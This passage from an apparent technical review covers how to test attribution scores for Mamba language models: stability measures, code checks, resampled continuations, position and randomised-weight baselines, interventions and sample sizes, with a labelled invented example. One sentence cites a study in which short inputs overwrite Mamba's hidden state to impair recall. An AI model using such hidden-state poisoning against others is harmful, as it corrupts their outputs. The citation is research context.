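In Mamba-130M, typos raised the mean score by 6.2%. In Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ, the edits lowered it by 2% to 7%. Mabrok and Zafari also report an increase for Mamba-2.8B. They describe the increase as confusion, saying the smaller models need more processing to interpret the noise, and the decrease as robustness, saying the SlimPJ model detects the noise and filters it out.

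Mamba's equations don't support this second interpretation very well. A layer ignores a token by using a small step size, which keeps A_t near 1, preserves the earlier content and tends to raise the scores of earlier tokens. Suppose token 3 in the three-token example is a misspelling. If the layer ignores it, with A_3 = 0.9 and B_3 = 0.1, the correct scores are 2.71, 1.90 and 0.10, with a mean of 1.57. If the misspelling clears the state, with A_3 = 0.2 and B_3 = 1, the mean is lower, at 1.43, even though the noise disrupted the layer more.

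Length could also contribute. Removing two articles shortens the example, including its 20 generated tokens, from 29 tokens to 27, which would lower the mean by 3% at a = 0.9 and by 6% at a = 0.99. If the misspellings added two tokens, the mean would rise by 2% and 6% respectively. However, length can't explain why typos raised the score in one model and lowered it in another, assuming both models tokenize the text the same way. Differences in the sampled continuations might explain this, since an edit can change what the model generates.

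We also shouldn't expect all four edits to have the same effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) points out that some word-level edits change a text's meaning, and that robustness tests should leave out such edits or change the expected answer. Replacing "man" with "person" barely changes the example, but the reordered version is no longer a sentence, so a score that stayed the same after reordering would be hard to trust.

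Typos can also change a model's output, even when a person would easily understand the text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 user requests. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on the clean text, typos lowered accuracy the most. Swapping adjacent words lowered it by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and lowercasing had no measurable effect. Accuracy fell nearly nine times as much in Qwen2-7B-Instruct as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Qwen2 was the most accurate model on clean text. Whether an attribution score should stay the same after a typo therefore depends on the model, so researchers need to record how the output changes.

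The mean score over a text can miss changes that matter to someone reading the scores. If three tokens score 3, 2 and 1 before an edit and 1, 2 and 3 after it, the mean is 2 both times, but the ranking has reversed. Doubling every score doubles the mean but doesn't change the ranking. To see whether an attribution has changed, it's better to match the words that appear in both versions and compare their scores, for example with a rank correlation.

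### Measuring local sensitivity

Researchers have several measures for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trace the first formal one to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018. If e(x) is the list of scores for input x, the measure is the largest value of

‖e(x) - e(x')‖ / ‖x - x'‖

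over nearby inputs x' for which the model predicts the same class. This is a local Lipschitz ratio, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A high value means an unstable explanation. Other measures average the change in the scores over a neighbourhood of the input, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. The choice between a maximum and an average matters. If nine edits leave the scores alone and one changes them by 1, the average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1.

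The Lipschitz ratio takes no account of what the model does. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change if the model's behaviour changes, even if the two inputs look alike and get the same prediction. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes a related point, that most stability measures assume a smooth model and can mislead when the model isn't smooth. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose three relative measures. Each one starts with the proportional change in every score and divides the size of this list of changes by a different quantity:

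- relative input stability divides by the proportional change in the input;
- relative representation stability divides by the proportional change in the model's internal values, such as the output of a hidden layer;
- relative output stability divides by the change in the logits.

The three-token example shows why the last of these suits a selective model. The contributions to y_3 are 0.36, 0.20 and 1.00 when A_3 = 0.2. Suppose one edit to token 3 raises A_3 to 0.3, another raises it to 0.9, and neither changes anything else.

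| | A_3 = 0.3 | A_3 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional change in the scores of tokens 1 and 2 | 50% each | 350% each |
| Size of the change in all three scores | 0.71 | 4.95 |
| Change in y_3 | 0.28 | 1.96 |
| Ratio | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The second edit changes both the scores and the output seven times as much as the first, so the scores are equally stable relative to the output. If both edits changed the input by the same amount, the Lipschitz ratio would be seven times as high for the second edit, and the scores would be rated less stable even though they followed the model correctly.

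These formulas need adapting for text. They assume tiny changes to the input, but replacing a token changes its embedding a lot, and a typo can change the number of tokens. Proportional changes are also unreliable for tokens with scores near zero, since a change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 900%. Dividing the total change in the scores by their total size would avoid this. The formulas also require the prediction to stay the same, which for text would mean that the model scores the same stored continuation before and after the edit.

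*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition that requires stability only under minor changes to unimportant features. This is closer to what a user wants, but applying it requires knowing which tokens are unimportant, which the attribution is supposed to determine. An independent test, such as changing a token and checking that the output barely changes, avoids this circularity.

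Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods with their measures and found none completely stable. They used three datasets about credit, bail and income, with 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 people's records. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, doing 12.7% better on average than the others. But it did worse than a random ranking in the deletion tests on larger Mamba models. Although these results come from very different models, they are a good reason not to choose an attribution method for its stability alone.

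### Small changes in the hidden state

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that small changes to the input don't grow as they pass through the recurrence within a Mamba layer. If they did, no attribution could be stable. The proof uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks. A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially.

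In a Mamba layer, each step multiplies a difference in the state by A_t = exp(Δ_t A). The exponent is therefore A times the average step size, for the state entry that decays most slowly. Since A can't be positive and step sizes can't be negative, the exponent is never above zero. For example, if A = -1 and the average step is 0.1, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.37 after ten tokens.

This result is more reassuring about rounding errors than about edits. The proof takes the step sizes as given, but editing a token changes its own step size and, through the convolution, those of the next few tokens. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for a token's effect on its own step size, but it also covers only one layer. In a stack of layers, an edit can change the second layer's inputs at every later position, which can change all of that layer's later step sizes. The initial difference may also be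 large, because a typo replaces one embedding with another. An exponent at or slightly below zero allows that difference to last for the rest of the text.

Halloran and colleagues also tested the effect of rounding by running Mamba and Pythia models in two 16-bit formats and comparing their MMLU accuracy with that of the 32-bit versions. The average differences were 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points for Mamba, and 0.13 and 0.41 for Pythia. Mamba's recurrence therefore doesn't seem to make it much more sensitive to rounding than a transformer. But accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same while individual answers change.

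Stability in this sense also does not show whether the state keeps the right information. A layer that cleared its state at every token would have a very negative exponent, because any difference between two runs would disappear immediately along with everything else the layer had stored. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that some short inputs can overwrite Mamba's hidden state and impair its recall of earlier text.

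## Which checks should a score pass before it is trusted?

A score that doesn't change when the input contains a typo can still come from faulty code or reflect only a token's position. Separate tests detect these problems. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first, because an indexing error would invalidate every later result.

### Checking the code

The first test is to take a recurrence small enough to work through by hand, freeze A_t, B_t and C_t, add a small amount ε to one input, rerun the recurrence, and divide the change in each output by ε. In the three-token example, adding 0.1 to x_1 changes the outputs by 0.1, 0.09 and 0.018. These changes total 0.208, and dividing by 0.1 gives 2.08, the correct Influence Score of token 1. The algorithm that Mabrok and Zafari printed fails this test because it omits a decay factor and returns 2.90.

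The language algorithm uses absolute values, so the test needs two runs. The first run uses absolute values in the recurrence, and the results should match exactly. The second uses the original signs, and any remaining gap shows how much cancellation the score ignores.

The perturbed run must also hold constant whatever the method holds constant. If it doesn't, correct code will fail the check, because the slope for token 3 is 1 with frozen parameters and -0.40 with selection included. Rounding also matters when the calculation isn't linear, because ε then has to be small. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so with ε = 0.000001, rounding alone can cause a 12% error in the slope. Using 64-bit numbers avoids this.

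Recomputing a layer's output from the extracted parameters tests whether the software reads the right parameters from a real model, which a toy recurrence can't test. The recomputed output should include the bypass and match the output the model produced. If the software leaves the factor Δ_t out of B_t, the outputs won't match.

The next check compares token-by-token and parallel computation on the same saved text. Kakati and Puhan recomputed their vision models step by step in 64-bit arithmetic, stored every hidden state, and compared the results with the released 32-bit models. The median difference in the quantity they were explaining was between one and two parts in ten million. If the gap is much larger than rounding would produce, the two runs may have started from different states or treated the first tokens of the convolution differently.

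Conservation is worth testing only for methods that claim it. A useful measure is the gap between the summed scores and the target, as a share of the target. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the summed scores against the target for Mamba-130M on film reviews, and MambaLRP's sums were much closer to the target than those of gradient times input. On the smaller of Kakati and Puhan's two vision models, the median gap was 82% for gradient times input and 31% for MambaLRP. That model has more additive constants that can absorb relevance. MambaLRP still had the second-best deletion result there, so a gap is a reason to find out where the relevance went, but not necessarily to reject the method.

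Conservation can also hold when the code is wrong. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their implementation, including swapped scan directions and a wrong SiLU derivative for inputs that don't change. Their tests caught all four, but the SiLU fault left conservation intact and showed up only when they moved the reference very close to the input, where their scores should approach ordinary gradients. Planting a fault is a quick way to find out whether a test can fail. For a language model, an obvious fault to plant is shifting A_t by one position.

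### Repeating the score on fixed text

The second check is to score the same saved tokens several times, first with identical settings and then with a different batch size or type of GPU, to detect randomness in the scoring itself. The report should include the largest change in any token's score and whether any tokens changed rank. Tiny changes between nearly tied tokens are harmless, but larger ones suggest a bug or an unsaved setting.

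Methods with random steps, such as SmoothGrad and Matryoshka Attribution, need a new seed for each repeat. The benchmark average can be stable across seeds even when the result for one model and task is not. Arora and colleagues trained the Matryoshka scores with three seeds and found a standard deviation of only 0.038 in the benchmark average. But for Llama on the harder version of the ARC science questions, the three seeds had a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the seed behind their main result gave 2.99.

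Passing this check means very little for a method with no random steps, because it will repeat its mistakes exactly.

### Sampling new continuations

The third check shows whether a score describes the prompt or just one continuation of it. For each prompt and temperature, generate at least 20 continuations with different seeds, save them all, and score the prompt's tokens with each. The report should include three numbers per temperature:

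- the standard deviation of each token's score, alongside its mean;
- the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, using prompt tokens only;
- the overlap of the highest-scoring tokens.

Rank correlation can stay high even when the top token changes. If the first- and fifth-ranked tokens of a 40-token prompt trade places, the correlation is still 0.997. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of top-ranked tokens by dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Two top-five lists that share four tokens have an index of 4/6 = 0.67, while two lists chosen at random from a prompt of this length would average about 0.07.

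Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used the same index to compare circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, all transformers. They also measured how often a circuit's prediction differed from the full model's, because circuits can overlap heavily and all be wrong.

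If scores vary a lot between continuations, the method may still be correct for each one, but a single run doesn't fairly describe the prompt. The result should then be either a distribution of scores or a score for one named continuation.

### Matched prompts and harmless edits

The fourth check tests whether length or wording changes the score. Prompts from different categories should have the same number of tokens, and so should their continuations, because longer texts have higher average Influence Scores. Edits to the wording should keep the meaning and the token count, for example by swapping one name for another that the tokeniser splits the same way.

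After each edit, the software rescores the saved continuation and records how much its log-probability changed. A researcher might treat a change smaller than 0.1, or roughly 10% in probability, as zero. The cases then fall into four groups.

| | Output stays about the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay about the same | Pass | The score may be missing a real change |
| Scores change | Probably unstable | The score may be right, so test it by intervention |

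The report should give the rank correlation before and after the edit separately for the two columns. Pooling them would penalise a score for reflecting what the model does. The lower-left group needs careful interpretation because a model can reach the same output in a different way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit found for a single behaviour. The search method or the model could have caused this change.

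### Comparing with position and chance

A score needs to do better than rules that ignore the words, the simplest of which assigns scores at random. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues included a random baseline in their deletion tests, and so did Kakati and Puhan, whose random maps averaged 0.010 on the smaller model (95% interval -0.013 to 0.034). The interval should include zero, as it does here. If it doesn't, the evaluation code is probably at fault.

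Recurrent models also need a position-only baseline. This baseline averages the scores at each position over a separate set of prompts of the same length, and uses these averages as the scores for every new prompt. Evaluators should report the rank correlation between the real scores and the baseline, and run both through the same tests.

Token position affects both main scores for Mamba language models. The Influence Score favours tokens with more text after them, and MambaLRP often favours the last few tokens. Neither Mabrok and Zafari nor Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a baseline that scores tokens by position alone in their main experiments, although MambaLRP's passkey test partly serves the same purpose.

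A score that only ties with the baseline may still be correct, because the nearest tokens may matter most on ordinary prompts. Testing it on prompts in which the decisive fact appears at many different positions can show whether the score tracks importance or only nearness.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed another control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a score explains what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They tested this on image classifiers by randomising layers cumulatively from the output downwards and, separately, one at a time. They also trained models on shuffled labels to see whether the scores depended on what the model had learned about the classes.

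Plain gradients changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same image however many layers were randomized. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the absolute scores kept much of their original pattern, but the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images much like those from some of the methods.

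*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the basic idea of the test but argues that the choice of task can confound the results. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, noise does extremely well on the test, because two sets of noise don't resemble each other. Second, randomising the top layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, that part stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and skip connections carry information around the random layers. A faithful score should therefore stay partly the same. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse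 than gradient methods on the randomisation test but better on a test that blurs parts of the image. They conclude that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods.

These objections apply to Mamba, whose residual stream is a set of skip connections. A layer's Influence Score depends only on that layer's weights and its input, so randomising the layers above can't change it. The test has to randomise the layer itself or the layers below. The scores before and after randomisation will probably still be somewhat similar, because Wang and colleagues found that influence already declined with distance before training. Subtracting the position-only baseline from both sets gives a fairer comparison.

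*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with randomised models into a statistical test. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. To apply the test to attribution, a researcher might measure how often the score finds a hidden passkey in the trained model and in B randomised copies. If r copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is (r + 1) / (B + 1). With twenty copies, the p-value is 1/21 = 0.048 if none of them does as well as the trained model, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

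Testing many layers requires more copies. For 24 layers, it takes about 480 with a simple correction that divides 0.05 by 24. According to the same paper, none of this requires retraining, and some controls, such as randomising a single block, take no more compute than a forward pass each. If the random copies do as well as the trained model, the score probably reflects the architecture or something superficial in the text, such as an unusual embedding.

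### Changing tokens and layers

The last check is whether the score predicts what happens when the input changes. For each prompt, the evaluator chooses a high-scored and a low-scored token a few positions apart, so that position can't explain the result. The evaluator then replaces each token with several plausible alternatives and rescores the saved continuation. Plausible replacements avoid some of the problems that blanks cause in deletion tests. Changing low-scored tokens as well is necessary to find any that affect the output despite their low scores.

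The simplest result to report is the share of prompts in which changing the high-scored token had the larger effect. Chance alone would give half, and with 40 prompts, at least 27 must show this result for it to be significant at the 5% level. Reports on signed scores should also include how often the sign was right. Layer scores can be tested by replacing a layer's output with its average over other prompts and comparing the effects for high-scored and low-scored layers.

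Scores can match the effects of tiny changes closely but those of large changes poorly. When Kakati and Puhan replaced a mechanism in one block with its reference values, the effect on the logit had a rank correlation of 0.29 with their score for recurrent content and -0.11 with their score for memory. When they used a reference extremely close to the input and simplified their convolution rule, scores and effects agreed to within 0.14%. Anyone who plans to use scores to decide what to edit should therefore test them on edits of the size they plan to make.

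If changing a high-scored token does not affect the model's output, the score may be wrong, or another part of the text may contain the same information. When a fact appears twice, changing both mentions together can distinguish these two explanations.

### How many runs, and runs of what

A 95% interval for a mean extends on each side by

t × CV / √n

as a share of the mean, where CV is the coefficient of variation, n the number of independent runs, and t a factor from Student's distribution that is close to 2 unless n is small. With a CV of 0.2, ten runs give 2.26 × 0.2 / 3.16, so the mean is known only to within 14% either way. Getting this down to 5% takes 64 runs, or 62 by the usual approximation of t as 1.96.

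Comparing two conditions is harder because both means are uncertain. With ten runs per condition and a CV of 0.2, the difference is known only to within about 19% of the mean. The highest and lowest prompt types in Mabrok and Zafari's larger models differed by 13% and 11%, so ten runs per type would not have been enough to distinguish them if the CV, which they don't report, was 0.2. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

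What counts as a run depends on the claim. Ten continuations of one prompt show how the model behaves on that prompt, but a claim about reasoning prompts in general needs many reasoning prompts. Méloux and colleagues make this explicit by defining the quantity of interest as an average over all prompts of a given kind, which a dataset can only estimate.

Tokens from the same text are not independent units either, because they share a hidden state and a continuation, and each token's Influence Score reuses most of the terms in its neighbour's. Suppose 40 prompts have 200 tokens each, and the scores of any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The 8,000 scores then contain only as much information about the mean as 383 independent scores, because 8,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 383. Treating all 8,000 as independent makes the confidence interval for the mean 4.6 times too narrow.

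Resampling whole prompts avoids this. Each resample draws 40 prompts at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt's continuations, edits and baseline scores together. The result is recalculated for each of 10,000 resamples, and the middle 95% of the values gives its interval. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, resamples pairs of clean and altered texts in the same way and records every seed.

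To show that a score is stable, it is better to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will usually fail to find one. When comparing methods, Kakati and Puhan set the margin at 0.10 on their deletion measure and called two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference stayed within it.

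The right margin depends on how the scores will be used. If a tool only suggests which paragraph a person should read first, it doesn't matter if neighbouring words swap scores, and finding the right paragraph in 80% of cases may be enough. Editing a single word because of its score requires a much stricter, word-level test. Comparing layers requires the sizes of the scores to be accurate as well as their order to be stable.

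### An invented case

Suppose a team wants to show customers which sentence of a delivery record led a Mamba model to its answer. They write 40 test records of ten sentences each. One sentence in each record gives the delivery date, and it appears in each of the ten positions in four records. A sentence's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Finite differences | Match |
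| Rerun on saved text | Same order of sentences in all 40 records |
| 20 new continuations per record | Coefficient of variation 0.04, mean rank correlation 0.98 |
| Customer's name changed, output unchanged | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Rank correlation with position-only baseline | 0.96 |
| Date sentence ranked first | Score 5 of 40, position-only baseline 4 of 40, chance 4 of 40 |

The score did only slightly better than the baseline, although its results in the first four rows look excellent. It ranked the last sentence highest in 39 of the 40 records, and the baseline did so in all 40. The score succeeded where the baseline failed in only one record, in which the date was in the ninth sentence. Resampling the records gives an interval of 0 to 7.5 percentage points for the score's advantage. Its repeatability was high partly because a sentence's position doesn't change from one run to the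 next.

The team then tests whether the model itself relied on the last sentence. In the 35 records where the score had missed the date sentence, they change the date and recompute the log-probability of the original answer. It falls by 3.0 on average, which cuts the answer's probability to about a twentieth. Changing a detail in the top-scored sentence lowers the log-probability by only 0.1. The model was using the date, so the score was wrong in these records.

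Subtracting the position-only baseline ranks the date sentence first in 16 of the 40 records. This is promising, but the team thought of the subtraction after seeing these results, so they need to test it on new records. Until then, they shouldn't show the scores to customers.

### Published results and the full list

Kakati and Puhan report more of these checks than the other papers on Mamba, including correctness, conservation, random scores, intervals and interventions. But their preprint covers only image models and has not yet been peer reviewed. For language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report conservation, random rankings, deletion tests and a passkey test. Pitorro and Treviso report how closely LaTIM's contributions add up, along with copying and translation tests. Liang and colleagues report deletion and evidence recall for DeltaTrace.

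Mabrok and Zafari varied the temperature, the prompts and the wording, but they report no random scores, randomised weights or interventions.

| Check | What to report | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences and recomputed outputs | Largest relative error | Wrong formula or parameters |
| Token-by-token against parallel computation | Largest relative difference | Different starting states or convolution inputs |
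| Conservation, if claimed | Gap as a share of the target | Relevance lost or counted twice |
| Rerun on fixed text | Largest change in any score | Hidden randomness or unsaved settings |
| New continuations | Spread, rank correlation and top-token overlap at each temperature | The score describes one continuation |
| Matched prompts and harmless edits | Change in scores, split by whether the output changed | Sensitivity to length or wording |
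| Random scores | Result with a 95% interval | Faulty evaluation, or a score no better than chance |
| Position-only baseline | Correlation with the score, and both results on the same tests | The score adds nothing to position |
| Randomised weights | Result for the trained model and at least 20 random copies | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Changed tokens or layers | Effects of high- and low-scored items, with an interval over prompts | The score doesn't predict the model's behaviour |
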